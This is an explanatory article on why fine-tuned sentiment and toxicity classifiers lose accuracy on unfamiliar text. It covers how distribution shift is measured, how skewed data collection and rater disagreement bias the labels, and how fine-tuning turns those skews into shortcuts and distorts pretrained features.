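# Why fine-tuned sentiment and toxicity classifiers fail on unfamiliar text

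## What sentiment and toxicity classifiers do, and what counts as a shifted test

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of text into fixed categories. Sentiment classifiers sort by the attitude a text expresses, usually positive or negative, and companies run them on product reviews and customer comments. Toxicity classifiers pick out abusive comments so a website can warn the writer, hold the comment back or send it to a moderator. The best known is Perspective API, a free service in 18 languages from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Researchers also use it, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats it as part of their field's measurement infrastructure. It will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

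Developers commonly build sentiment and toxicity classifiers by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of unlabelled text and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. The classifier tends to score well on text held back from the same collection as those examples, but often scores much worse on text from other sources.

### From comment to decision

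One comment on a news article begins "Maybe you should learn to write a coherent sentence". It comes from CivilComments, a large collection of comments that paid raters marked for toxicity. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of shifted tests, gives it as an example of one they found toxic.

A fine-tuned classifier first cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker token in front. BERT, the Google language model on which many of these classifiers rest, accepts at most 512 tokens. Its encoder, the part that turns text into numbers, has 12 layers in the standard size. Each layer recomputes a list of 768 numbers for every token, taking the other tokens into account. The classifier then keeps only the marker token's final list, *h*, as a summary of the whole comment, as *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) sets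 out. A classification layer multiplies *h* by a matrix of weights *W*. This gives one raw score per label, and the softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{(Wh)_c}}{\sum_k e^{(Wh)_k}}$$

If the raw scores are 2.0 for "toxic" and 0.4 for "harmless", the probability of "toxic" is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^0.4), or about 0.83. Sentiment classifiers work the same way with other labels.

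The classifier outputs a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the site acts on it. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for comment software that news sites use, describes an early system that used Perspective scores with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scored higher got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scored too high, the software withheld it and sent it to a moderator, who saw the score and decided whether to publish it. Our comment, at 0.83, would have triggered the warning. With the same model and a threshold of 0.9, it would have been published immediately.

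The weights come from training. A new classification layer starts with arbitrary values in *W*, so its first probabilities mean nothing. Developers measure how wrong they are with the cross-entropy loss, which *KNN-BERT* (2021) writes out for a classifier of this kind:

$$\ell = -\sum_c y_c \log p(c \mid h)$$

*y_c* is 1 for the label the raters chose and 0 for every other label, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the raters' label. If the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.83, the loss is about 0.18 if the raters said "toxic" and 1.78 if they said "harmless". The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, moves all the weights, in both the encoder and *W*, a little in the direction that lowers it, and goes on to the next batch. Koh and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier this way, using DistilBERT,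 a smaller relative of BERT, on 269,038 comments in batches of 16, for up to five passes through the data.

Over the whole training set, the aim is to find the weights θ that make the average loss as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The standard training objective, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set. Every comment has equal weight, whatever group it mentions, so a kind of comment that makes up 4% of the data supplies 4% of the terms in the average. The objective has no term for text outside the training set. Training favours any feature that lowers the average loss, whether or not it relates to why the raters chose the label.

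### Sentiment, toxicity and hate speech

Jigsaw's Perspective API defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion (*Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*). It also gives separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and some other attributes.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of 3,728 short test texts, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. It defines protected groups by characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) likewise distinguishes hate speech from personal attacks, which are directed at an individual and need not be motivated by the victim's identity.

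Several HateCheck sentences show that negative sentiment, toxicity and hate speech can occur separately. "I really can't stand cauliflower" is negative in sentiment, but neither toxic nor hateful. "You make me sick", said to another commenter, is negative and toxic, but it is not hate speech because it attacks a person rather than a group. "Artists are parasites to our society" attacks a group, but it is not hate speech because artists are not a protected group. The same sentence about immigrants would be hate speech. Swearing is a poor guide to these labels, since people also swear when they have lost their keys, and saying that one would rather die than date a member of some group is hateful without a single rude word. A post can also be toxic when its sentiment is positive, as in the happy but insulting "Best day ever, they finally fired that idiot".

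A classifier learns the definitions its raters followed, and these differ between datasets. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, separates hate from "abuse", which includes swearing and name-calling. One of the definitions that *Define Your Terms* (2024) gathers from earlier datasets counts a message as hate speech only if its main target is immigrants or refugees.

### Four kinds of shift

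If *x* is a text and *y* is its correct label, a dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(x, y). A test is out-of-distribution when P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y). *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition, which covers several quite different situations.

The most familiar shift is to a new kind of text. For example, a sentiment classifier trained only on book reviews might be given an Amazon review complaining that a product "tilts forward a little bit". That complaint doesn't apply to books, so the training data held little to connect the phrase with a disappointed customer. The distribution of inputs, P(x), has changed, although "positive" and "negative" still mean the same thing. Li, Liu and colleagues call this covariate shift in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*. Their examples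 include a shift from short film reviews by experts to long ones by amateurs.

The share of harmful posts can also change while the posts stay much the same. "You are an idiot" is toxic on any site, but insults like it may make up 10% of a training set and 1% of the comments on a well-run forum. This is a shift in P(y), the distribution of labels.

A third possibility is a new mix of groups. "As a Christian, I will not be patronizing any of those businesses" is a harmless comment from CivilComments, and comments like it would be far more common on a church's website than in the training data. Koh and colleagues describe the data as a mixture, P = Σ q_d P_d, in which each domain *d* has its own distribution P_d and a share q_d. In what they call subpopulation shift, every test domain was present in training and only the shares differ. When the test domains are absent from training altogether,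 they speak of domain generalisation. (Li and colleagues use "sub-population" more loosely, and include different types of product under it.)

Finally, the meaning of the label may change, which is a shift in P(y | x). Röttger and colleagues count "Women are disgusting" as hate speech, but under the definition that covers only immigrants and refugees, it is not. A model that had learned the first definition perfectly would be marked wrong on this sentence under the second, and training it on more text of the same kind with the old labels would not help.

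In practice, these shifts usually occur together. When a classifier trained on news comments is tested on tweets, the vocabulary is new, the rate of abuse is probably different, and the people who labelled the tweets may have followed different instructions.

### Counting the errors

The table shows a hypothetical test on 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic. It sorts the comments by the classifier's score and by whether they name a social group.

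| Comments | Score below 0.5 | 0.5 to below 0.8 | 0.8 or higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no group named | 740 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Harmless, group named | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Toxic, no group named | 6 | 9 | 45 | 60 |
| Toxic, group named | 4 | 6 | 30 | 40 |

With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier flags the 125 comments in the right-hand score column and is correct on 925 of the 1,000, an accuracy of 92.5%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, 50 of 900, or 5.6%. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses, 25 of 100, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 75 of 125, or 60%. So four in ten flags are mistakes, although the false positive rate is only 5.6%. Precision falls when toxic comments become rarer, even if both error rates stay the same.

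Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would cut the false negative rate to 10% and raise the false positive rate to 13.3%. AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. If we treat all comments in the same score column as tied, the AUC is 0.91.

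These figures don't show whether errors fall more heavily on some groups. The classifier flags 2.5% of harmless comments that name no group, but 30% of those that name one. Worst-group accuracy makes such gaps visible because it is the accuracy on whichever combination of group and label the classifier handles worst. In the table, that is the 70% on harmless comments that name a group. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues compute it over 16 combinations, from eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White) and two labels. They split by label because two identities could have equal overall accuracy even if the errors on one were all harmless comments flagged and the errors on the other were all toxic comments missed. They decided against computing AUC separately for each identity because doing so assumes a site could set a different threshold for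 each.

### When the new text is simply harder

The usual way to measure the damage from a shift is to subtract a model's score on the new source from its score on held-out text from its training source. Koh and colleagues object that the scores can differ both because the model wasn't trained for the new text and because that text may be harder for any model. Sarcastic posts, for instance, might defeat even a classifier trained only on sarcastic posts. The difference in scores would then include errors that the shift didn't cause.

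Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, make the point with three imaginary sources. A model trained on source A scores 90 on A, and 75 on both B and C. Its source drop, the loss compared with its score at home, is 15 points in each case. Now suppose that a model trained on B would score 80 on B, and one trained on C only 70 on C. Measured against these, the target drop is 5 points on B, and on C it is minus 5: the outsider does better than the native. The two measures differ by exactly the gap in difficulty:

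source drop = target drop + (score at home on the old source − score at home on the new source)

For B that is 15 = 5 + 10, and for C it is 15 = −5 + 20.

How much this matters varies by task. Across fine-tuned models, Calderon and colleagues found that the gap in difficulty accounted for 83% of the variation in source drops when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but only 34% for sentiment. The objection is sound, but it explains only part of the evidence on fine-tuned sentiment classifiers.

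The cleanest control keeps the test text fixed and changes only the training data. This means training a second model on the new source, with as many examples as the first model had, and comparing the two on the same test. Koh and colleagues tried this with Amazon reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating. A model trained on books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.4% on those categories and 75.2% on clothing, which was not in its training data. Subtracting one score from the other, as is usual, gives a loss of only 0.2 points. But a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0% on the same clothing test, so the real loss was nearly eight points. The subtraction missed it because clothing reviews are easier to classify. Pet supplies showed the same pattern with a smaller gap, with 76.8% for the outside model and 78.8% for the one trained on that category. In most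 other categories the gap was modest or absent, though some of the comparison models had far fewer reviews to learn from, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they are.

People often reuse an old model because labelled text from the new source is scarce. A version of the control that needs less new text trains the second model on a mixture of old and new text. This can understate how well a model trained only on new text would do, but it does test whether a single model can handle both sources. If even that isn't possible, comparison with held-out training text is still reasonable when many sources are split at random between training and test, since neither set should then be harder. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead divides a drop in performance into three parts, due to a larger share of hard but familiar examples, a changed relation between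 input and label, and examples that were rare or missing in training. It demonstrates the method on tables and images, not on text.

For toxicity, the control of training a classifier on the test group alone has proved impractical. Comments that mention Black people, for example, make up less than 4% of the CivilComments training data, too few to train a good classifier. Koh and colleagues therefore compare accuracy on the worst group with average accuracy. With standard training, the worst-group figure is 56.0% and the average is 92.2%. They acknowledge that part of this gap may arise because some groups' comments are harder to classify. Raters may disagree more often about comments that mention certain groups, and no model can fully match noisy labels.

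## How collecting and labelling text skews the training data

Abusive posts are rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that they make up between 0.1% and 3% of tweets. At those rates, finding 1,000 abusive examples would mean reading about 33,000 to a million randomly chosen tweets. Dataset makers therefore search where they expect abuse, then have people label what they find. The search makes the label correlate with particular words, topics and authors, and the labels also reflect the raters' own definitions and habits.

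### Where collectors look

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and other online abuse. Dataset creators searched for keywords or hashtags in 73 cases, collected comments on particular pages or accounts in 26, and collected what particular users wrote in 25. Many combined these methods.

Seven datasets contain posts selected by the scores of an existing model, such as Perspective. Raters may therefore never see abuse that the model misses. Keyword searches also miss some abuse. In *THOS* (2023), a hand-labelled Twitter dataset, about 55% of the posts labelled as hate speech contain no offensive language, so a search for swear words and slurs would miss them.

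Starting with a random sample and adding to it skews the data less. One large dataset of Wikipedia discussion comments combines a random sample with comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) counts 15,362 toxic comments in this set of roughly 160,000, or just under 10%. The random sample keeps ordinary conversation in the data, but identity terms such as "gay" still occur disproportionately in the toxic comments.

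### Football as a sign of abuse

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, built what became the most frequently used dataset in the field. They first searched manually for slurs and other terms about minorities, and noted which terms and accounts recurred in hateful tweets. Then they queried Twitter for 17 terms, including some slurs but also "immigrant", "gamergate" and "MKR", the hashtag of the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*, whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The searches returned 136,052 tweets in two months. They labelled 16,914 of these, 3,383 as sexist and 1,972 as racist. Almost a third of the dataset is hateful, more than ten times the highest estimate for Twitter as a whole.

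There is a good reason to collect tweets by searching for particular terms. The same search returns both hateful tweets about Muslims and harmless ones, such as a tweet arguing that a ban on Muslims entering the country "doesn't solve anything". A model trained on both has some chance of learning that the search term alone doesn't make a tweet hateful.

For other words, the dataset lacks harmless examples. Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in the dataset by how strongly they were associated with the abusive label, and the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of the tweets are about whether women should commentate on football, and a large share of those are sexist. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, the top ten were nearly all swear words and slurs.

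Wiegand and colleagues tested how this affects a classifier by training FastText, a word-based program older and simpler than BERT, on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. It flagged 70% of 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport". The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% to be abusive, so at least 325 of the roughly 350 flags were mistakes.

The usual test on held-out tweets hides this problem, because football predicts abuse there too. The classifier's F1 score on that test was 80.5 out of 100. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the share of a class that the classifier finds. The score here is an average over the abusive and harmless classes.) Removing 25 topic words such as "football" and "announcer" from the data lowered the score to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms lowered it to 76.3, but this result is harder to interpret because some search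 terms are slurs, which a classifier ought to use. A loss of about six points from deleting 0.2% of the vocabulary is notable, but the classifier kept most of its score. Wiegand and colleagues point out that other skewed words remained in the data.

Testing on other datasets removes whatever help the remaining words gave. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored between 53.0 and 61.7 on five other collections. One trained on Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on the near-random Twitter sample, close to the 87.3 scored by one trained on that sample itself. Sampling is probably only part of the explanation. The collections also differ in source, and abuse that contains no recognised abusive word is harder for any classifier to learn. Only 44% of the abusive tweets in the Waseem and Hovy data contain such a word, compared with about 76% in the near-random sample.

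### A handful of authors

Most of the hateful tweets in this dataset also come from very few people. Waseem and Hovy report that nine users wrote all the racist tweets and 613 wrote the sexist ones, but they don't say how many tweets each user contributed. Wiegand and colleagues counted 1,915 racist tweets from a single account and 2,268 sexist tweets from two others. Those are 97% of the racist tweets and 67% of the sexist ones in the original dataset. Wiegand and colleagues give 99% and more than 70% because their copy of the dataset was slightly smaller.

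Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, could retrieve only 14,949 of the tweets by late 2018, because some had disappeared from Twitter. In their copy, two users had written 65% of the tweets labelled hateful. They calculated that a program could reach an F1 of 87 just by labelling those two users' tweets hateful and all others harmless. A classifier that never sees usernames can do something similar by learning an author's favourite subjects and turns of phrase.

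Arango and colleagues re-examined two neural classifiers whose developers had reported F1 scores of 93 and 94. Both scores were inflated because test data had leaked into training, a problem unrelated to who wrote the tweets. One team had derived its word features from the whole dataset, including the tweets it later used for testing. The other had tripled the hateful tweets before dividing the data, so copies of the same tweet appeared in both the training and test sets. Correcting these mistakes lowered the scores to 73.1 and 79.6.

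Next, the researchers divided the data so that no author had tweets in both the training and test sets, and merged "racist" and "sexist" into one hateful class. The scores fell to 43.9 and 34.9. One system now found 15.4% of the hateful tweets in the test set, and the other found 3.5%.

This test is severe because each training part had to hold at least 85% of every class. That forced the most prolific authors into training, so the only hateful tweets left for the test were by minor authors. The scores are also hard to compare exactly with the earlier ones because the number of classes changed from three to two. Still, both systems missed at least 84% of the hateful tweets by unfamiliar people, which shows that they had learned a few authors and their subjects far better than hate speech. Neither system was a fine-tuned language model, but a fine-tuned model would learn from the same lopsided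 examples.

### Definitions that don't match

After posts are collected, raters need to know what to look for. Wang and colleagues found no definition of hate speech for 23 of their 135 datasets. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) compares the definitions used for six English datasets. Waseem and Hovy used a list of eleven criteria, under which a tweet counts if it criticises a minority "without a well founded argument" or defends xenophobia. The definition for another Twitter dataset covers tweets that express hatred of a group or aim to humiliate its members, and merely offensive tweets go in a separate class.

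Fortuna and colleagues could find no definitions for the six categories used to label a set of Wikipedia comments released for a public competition. Insults were supposed to be a subtype of toxic comments, yet 301 comments were labelled "insult" but not "toxic".

Fortuna and colleagues also tried to measure how far apart the categories are. They represented each post by the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together, and then averaged the posts in each category. "Toxic" in the Wikipedia data and "aggression" in a Facebook dataset are both umbrella terms for bad behaviour, but their averages were not close. The average for Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets was closer to that of the toxic Wikipedia comments than to that of the "misogynous" tweets in another dataset. These averages reflect topic and source as well as definition, so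 they can't prove that raters applied different standards, and the written definitions are better evidence of that.

According to *Beyond Toxic* (2023), the makers of one Twitter dataset told raters that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hate speech, while raters for another dataset had to pick out comments they "personally found toxic". Pooling such datasets to get more examples risks training a model on near-identical posts with opposite labels.

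### Raters who disagree

People who share a definition still disagree about how to apply it. Waseem and Hovy labelled their tweets themselves and then had a gender studies student review the labels. They had marked "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" as sexist, but she saw no sexism in it. Sexism accounted for 85% of their disagreements with her, and many of the disagreements arose from missing context.

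Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The raters disagreed at least slightly on 85% of them. The figure is high partly because a comment counted as disputed unless all five raters chose the same point on a five-point scale, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and partly because the researchers deliberately included many contentious comments. Half of the comments had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range in which raters had agreed least in a pilot.

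The spread of the ratings better shows how serious the disagreement was. The median variance was 0.8, which results when, for example, four people choose "not at all toxic" and one chooses "moderately toxic". Raters disagreed widely, with a variance of 3 or more, on 7.5% of the comments.

Toxicity ratings depended partly on who was rating. With other traits held constant, the odds that an LGBTQ+ person rated a comment as at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times those for a person who was not LGBTQ+, enough to raise a 30% chance of such a rating to about 41%. The odds ratio was 1.48 for people who had been targets of toxic content, and 1.84 for people who called religion very important compared with those who called it unimportant. People who had seen others targeted were less likely to call a comment toxic. Men and women did not differ significantly.

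In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) gave the same 25,500 comments from CivilComments to three pools of American raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a comparison pool of people who were neither. Each pool supplied five ratings per comment. On average, the pools gave similar ratings. The comparison pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, a small but statistically significant difference, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The gap was wider for threats, where the comparison pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

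The two pools sometimes disagreed sharply about a comment. Four of the five comparison raters found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. For 12.5% of the comments, the two pools' average ratings differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of the comments on which the averages were equal. But each pool gave only five ratings per comment, so chance alone produces some gaps of a full point. Any two groups of people might also disagree more about comments on identity than about other comments.

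Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate BERT model on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, the suite of short test sentences, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the comparison pool and 0.71 for the African American pool. On test comments from CivilComments, the order was reversed. Since all three models learned from the same texts, the differences must come from the labels or from randomness in training.

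Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and, for 78 of them, found no information about who the raters were. Users of those datasets can't tell, for instance, whether the people who labelled tweets in African American English knew the dialect.

Most dataset makers then reduce the ratings to a single label. In the survey, 48 datasets used a simple majority vote. The makers of nine others discarded posts on which raters disagreed, which leaves a classifier with fewer difficult cases to learn from and can make the test easier too. Under a majority vote, a comment that three of five raters found toxic gets the same label as one that all five did, and training pushes the predicted probability towards 1 for both. An alternative is to use the share of raters as the target, as the makers of one dataset in *Beyond Toxic* did. With three votes out of five, the cross-entropy loss becomes

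$$\ell = -0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log (1-p)$$

where *p* is the predicted probability of "toxic". This loss is smallest at *p* = 0.6, so the model learns that the comment is a close call.

### Where sentiment labels come from

Sentiment labels are easier to get than toxicity labels because shops and review sites hold millions of texts with star ratings, which developers can use as labels without paying raters. But a star rating applies to the whole purchase, and the text may cover only part of it. If someone gives a novel one star because it arrived torn, then spends most of the review praising the plot, a positive text gets a negative label. Developers who want two clean classes often drop three-star reviews, which removes many lukewarm and mixed opinions. A classifier trained on the remaining reviews can't label a text as neither positive nor negative. The data also leaves out everyone who didn't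 care enough to write a review.

Reviews of a single type of product leave out meanings that words have in other contexts. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about brakes, and a collection of film reviews contains many examples of the first use and almost none of the second.

Some dataset makers instead pay crowd workers to write short sentences, which lets them cover more subjects and include neutral examples. But workers asked for a negative sentence tend to write a plainly negative one, such as "The waiter was rude and the soup was cold." The resulting datasets lack long reviews that change sentiment halfway through, sarcastic replies that make sense only under someone else's post, and the slang people use with friends. Asking workers for sentences that fool an existing classifier produces harder examples, but these reflect that classifier's particular weaknesses.

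### What more of the same data would cure

Collecting more data can reduce some of these faults. A collection ten times the size of CivilComments, from the same source, would have roughly ten times as many comments that mention Black people, which are scarce in the original. Collecting more ratings per comment also evens out careless or inconsistent votes. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, ten people rated each of 200 comments, and for 78% of the comments, five ratings were enough to come within 10% of the ten-person average.

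A skewed search doesn't improve with size. Suppose that a share *a* of all tweets mentioning football are abusive, and that the search picks up the abusive ones *k* times as readily as the harmless ones. The share *a′* in the collected data then follows from

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = k \cdot \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If *a* is 5% and *k* is 50, *a′* is about 72%. The formula does not include the number of tweets, so collecting ten times as many would make the estimate more precise but leave it just as wrong. Adding randomly chosen tweets that mention football would lower the figure. Wiegand and colleagues recommend this, but warn that it wouldn't fix the many other skewed words in the Waseem and Hovy data.

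More tweets by the same few authors wouldn't help. Arango and colleagues instead limited each author to 250 tweets per class and added hateful tweets from a second dataset. This left 7,006 tweets, fewer than half of the original 14,949. They trained two systems on the old set and on the new one, and tested them on a third dataset, about immigrants and women. With the new training set, F1 on the hateful tweets rose from 21 to 53 for one system and from 22 to 62 for the other.

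Much of that gain came from flagging more tweets of every kind. The false positive rate rose from 4.1% to 57.6% for the first system and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the second, which is too high for use on any website. F1 averaged over both classes rose by only about four points for the first system and seven for the second. The added tweets brought new topics as well as new authors, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But a set half the size of the original did somewhat better overall, which suggests that the original's main fault was not having too few tweets.

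Whether extra votes correct a label depends on whether the raters' mistakes cancel out. If one rater in five misreads a sarcastic comment, extra votes will outweigh the error. If nearly everyone in the pool misreads it, more votes from the same pool will confirm the wrong label, and only different raters or clearer instructions can change it. Similarly, another million film reviews would teach a sentiment classifier more about film reviews but still very little about reviews of brakes.

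## How fine-tuning turns a skew in the data into a shortcut

A skew in the training data does harm once the model learns to use it as a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that the model relies on because it predicts the label in training, even though it does not determine the label. The word "football" was a shortcut for the program trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets. A model with a single feature shows how large the resulting errors can be.

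### One word, one weight

Take an invented set of 100,000 comments, of which 10,000, or 10%, are toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 500 of them, and 300 of those, or 60%, are toxic. The only thing our model knows about a comment is whether it contains the word:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w\,x$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of "toxic", and *x* is 1 if the comment contains "gay" and 0 if it doesn't. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a comment is toxic. The cross-entropy loss is smallest when *p* equals the actual share of toxic comments in each of the two groups. Without the word, 9,700 comments are toxic and 89,800 are harmless, so *b* is ln(9,700/89,800), or about −2.23. With the word, the log-odds must be ln(300/200), or about 0.41. The weight of the word is the difference:

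$$w \approx 0.41 + 2.23 \approx 2.6$$

"My brother is gay and lives in Leeds" therefore scores 0.60, like every other comment with the word in it. If a website uses the model and only 5% of the comments there that contain "gay" are toxic, that score is twelve times too high. If other comments on the site are toxic as often as in the training data, the correct weight for the word would be about −0.7, making it slight evidence that a comment is harmless.

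A score of 0.60 would not trigger a warning at a threshold of 0.8. But in a model with more features, the weights add up. A weight of 2.6 multiplies the odds of "toxic" by about 14. If the rest of a comment is slightly sharp in tone and would score 0.25 alone, adding the word raises the score to 0.82.

In a model with more features, the weight of "gay" would probably be smaller too. If many of the 300 toxic comments also contain an insult, the insult accounts for part of their toxicity. A model that uses the whole sentence could in principle account for nearly all of their toxicity without giving "gay" any weight.

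### Why a model with access to context still uses the word

Fine-tuned language models still contain the information needed to read a sentence properly. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to extract grammatical information from BERT's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning. One of their fine-tuning tasks was MNLI, a large dataset in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The small networks scored 97.5 out of 100 at identifying parts of speech before fine-tuning and 97.4 after. At working out who did what to whom, they scored 92.9 before and 92.5 after. Yet earlier studies had found that models fine-tuned on such tasks often answer by simple rules, such as counting the words that two sentences share. Merchant and colleagues concluded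 that the grammatical information survives fine-tuning, but the model may not always use it to make predictions.

The arithmetic of training helps explain this. Suppose the model has already learned the overall rate and gives each of our invented comments a score of 0.10. With cross-entropy loss, each comment pushes the weights by an amount equal to its error, so a toxic comment containing "gay" pushes that word's weight up by 0.9 and a harmless one pushes it down by 0.1. The 300 toxic comments push it up by a total of 270, while the 200 harmless ones push it down by only 20. The pushes balance when the score reaches 0.60, where 300 × 0.4 and 200 × 0.6 are both 120. Changing this one weight cuts the average loss on these 500 comments from 1.42 to 0.67.

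Learning to use the context could bring the loss closer to zero. But the model would have to learn many things from 500 examples, such as how people use the word as an insult and how they use it about themselves. Only 200 of these examples contradict the shortcut. They make up 0.2% of the terms in the average loss, and standard training gives them no extra weight (unlike Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-scoring group).

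A large network can also get those 200 comments right without learning anything general, by memorising an unusual name or phrase in each. Tomihari and Sato (2024) point out in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* that full fine-tuning may reach perfect accuracy on the training set. The errors that drive learning are then close to zero, so training has effectively finished, even if the model has only memorised the exceptions. Those memorised exceptions don't help it classify a new comment, so it still relies on the shortcut.

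In *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) analysed a small two-layer network whose training examples each contain two features. One feature agrees with the label equally often in every source of data, while how often the other agrees varies by source. In their illustration, the stable feature matches the label 75% of the time, and the unstable one matches it 90% of the time in one training source and 80% in the other. They proved that standard training learns both features, but that the unstable one gains more strength at every step when it predicts the label better on average.

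The proof uses a network far simpler than BERT and data modelled on images. It also assumes that both features are equally easy to detect, whereas in text a word is much easier to detect than a sentence's meaning, which should favour the shortcut even more. On the other hand, every example in the proof contains both features, while "gay" occurs in only one in 200 of our comments. The result makes it plausible that a fine-tuned classifier has learned both the shortcut and a better feature, and it is consistent with the success of last-layer retraining, which leaves the encoder unchanged.

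### How fine-tuning can damage good features

A second problem can arise even if the data has no skew. Before fine-tuning, the encoder has learned useful features from a huge amount of text. But the arbitrary starting weights of the classification layer make the first errors large, whatever the quality of the features, and training corrects them by changing the encoder as well as the layer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, call the result feature distortion. (This is a different team from the one that studied disagreement among raters.)

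They analysed a simplified model in which the encoder is a matrix *B*, the classification layer is a list of weights *v*, and the output for an input *x* is *v*ᵀ*Bx*. If the loss is the squared difference between the output and the correct value *y*, its gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B\, \ell = 2\,(v^\top B x - y)\; v\, x^\top$$

The term in brackets is the error, which is large at the start. Because of the last factor, *x*ᵀ, each update changes only how the encoder handles inputs that overlap with the training example. If an input has nothing in common with any training example, its features don't change. But the classification layer has adapted to the changed features of the training examples, and it applies the same weights to every input.

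Suppose a pretrained encoder has one feature for insults, which equals 1 for both "idiot" and "muppet", and the correct output for both words is also 1. Only "idiot" occurs in the training data. The classification layer multiplies the feature by a single weight, which starts at zero. If training changes the encoder and the layer together in very small steps, the feature's value for "idiot" rises to 1.27 and the weight rises to 0.79, which gives the correct output of 1. The feature's value for "muppet" is still 1, so the output is only 0.79. If training had changed only the classification layer, the weight would have risen to 1 and the output would have been correct for both words.

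This suggests a simple remedy of training the classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. When the second stage begins, the errors are already small, so there is less pressure on the encoder to change.

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea only on images, using ten shifts between datasets, such as from sketches to photographs. Full fine-tuning gave an average accuracy of 85.1% on images like the training data and 59.3% on shifted ones. Training only the classification layer gave 82.9% and 66.2%. The two-stage method did best on both, with 85.7% and 68.9%. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier did not close the gap, even when the researchers used the shifted images to choose when to stop.

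Full fine-tuning did better than training the classification layer alone on two of the ten shifts, both with test images deliberately made to resemble the training set. It could also do better when the pretrained features were poor. The damage therefore depends on a good pretrained encoder and a large shift. Fine-tuning also affected familiar and unfamiliar inputs much more similarly than in the mathematical analysis. In one animal dataset, it moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted ones.

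Evidence from language models supports parts of this account. Two years earlier, Merchant and colleagues had compared BERT's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning by checking whether the same words stayed close to each other. Fine-tuning on MNLI or a reading comprehension dataset changed the numbers far more for text from the training source than for sentences from Wikipedia, and most of the change was in the top few layers. The theory predicts this pattern, but Wikipedia is an unusual example of unfamiliar text because BERT's pretraining data included it. The experiment also didn't test whether the change made predictions worse.

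In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied BERT-family models on five language tasks. They found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving their earlier arrangement, so the word "distortion" may overstate the damage.

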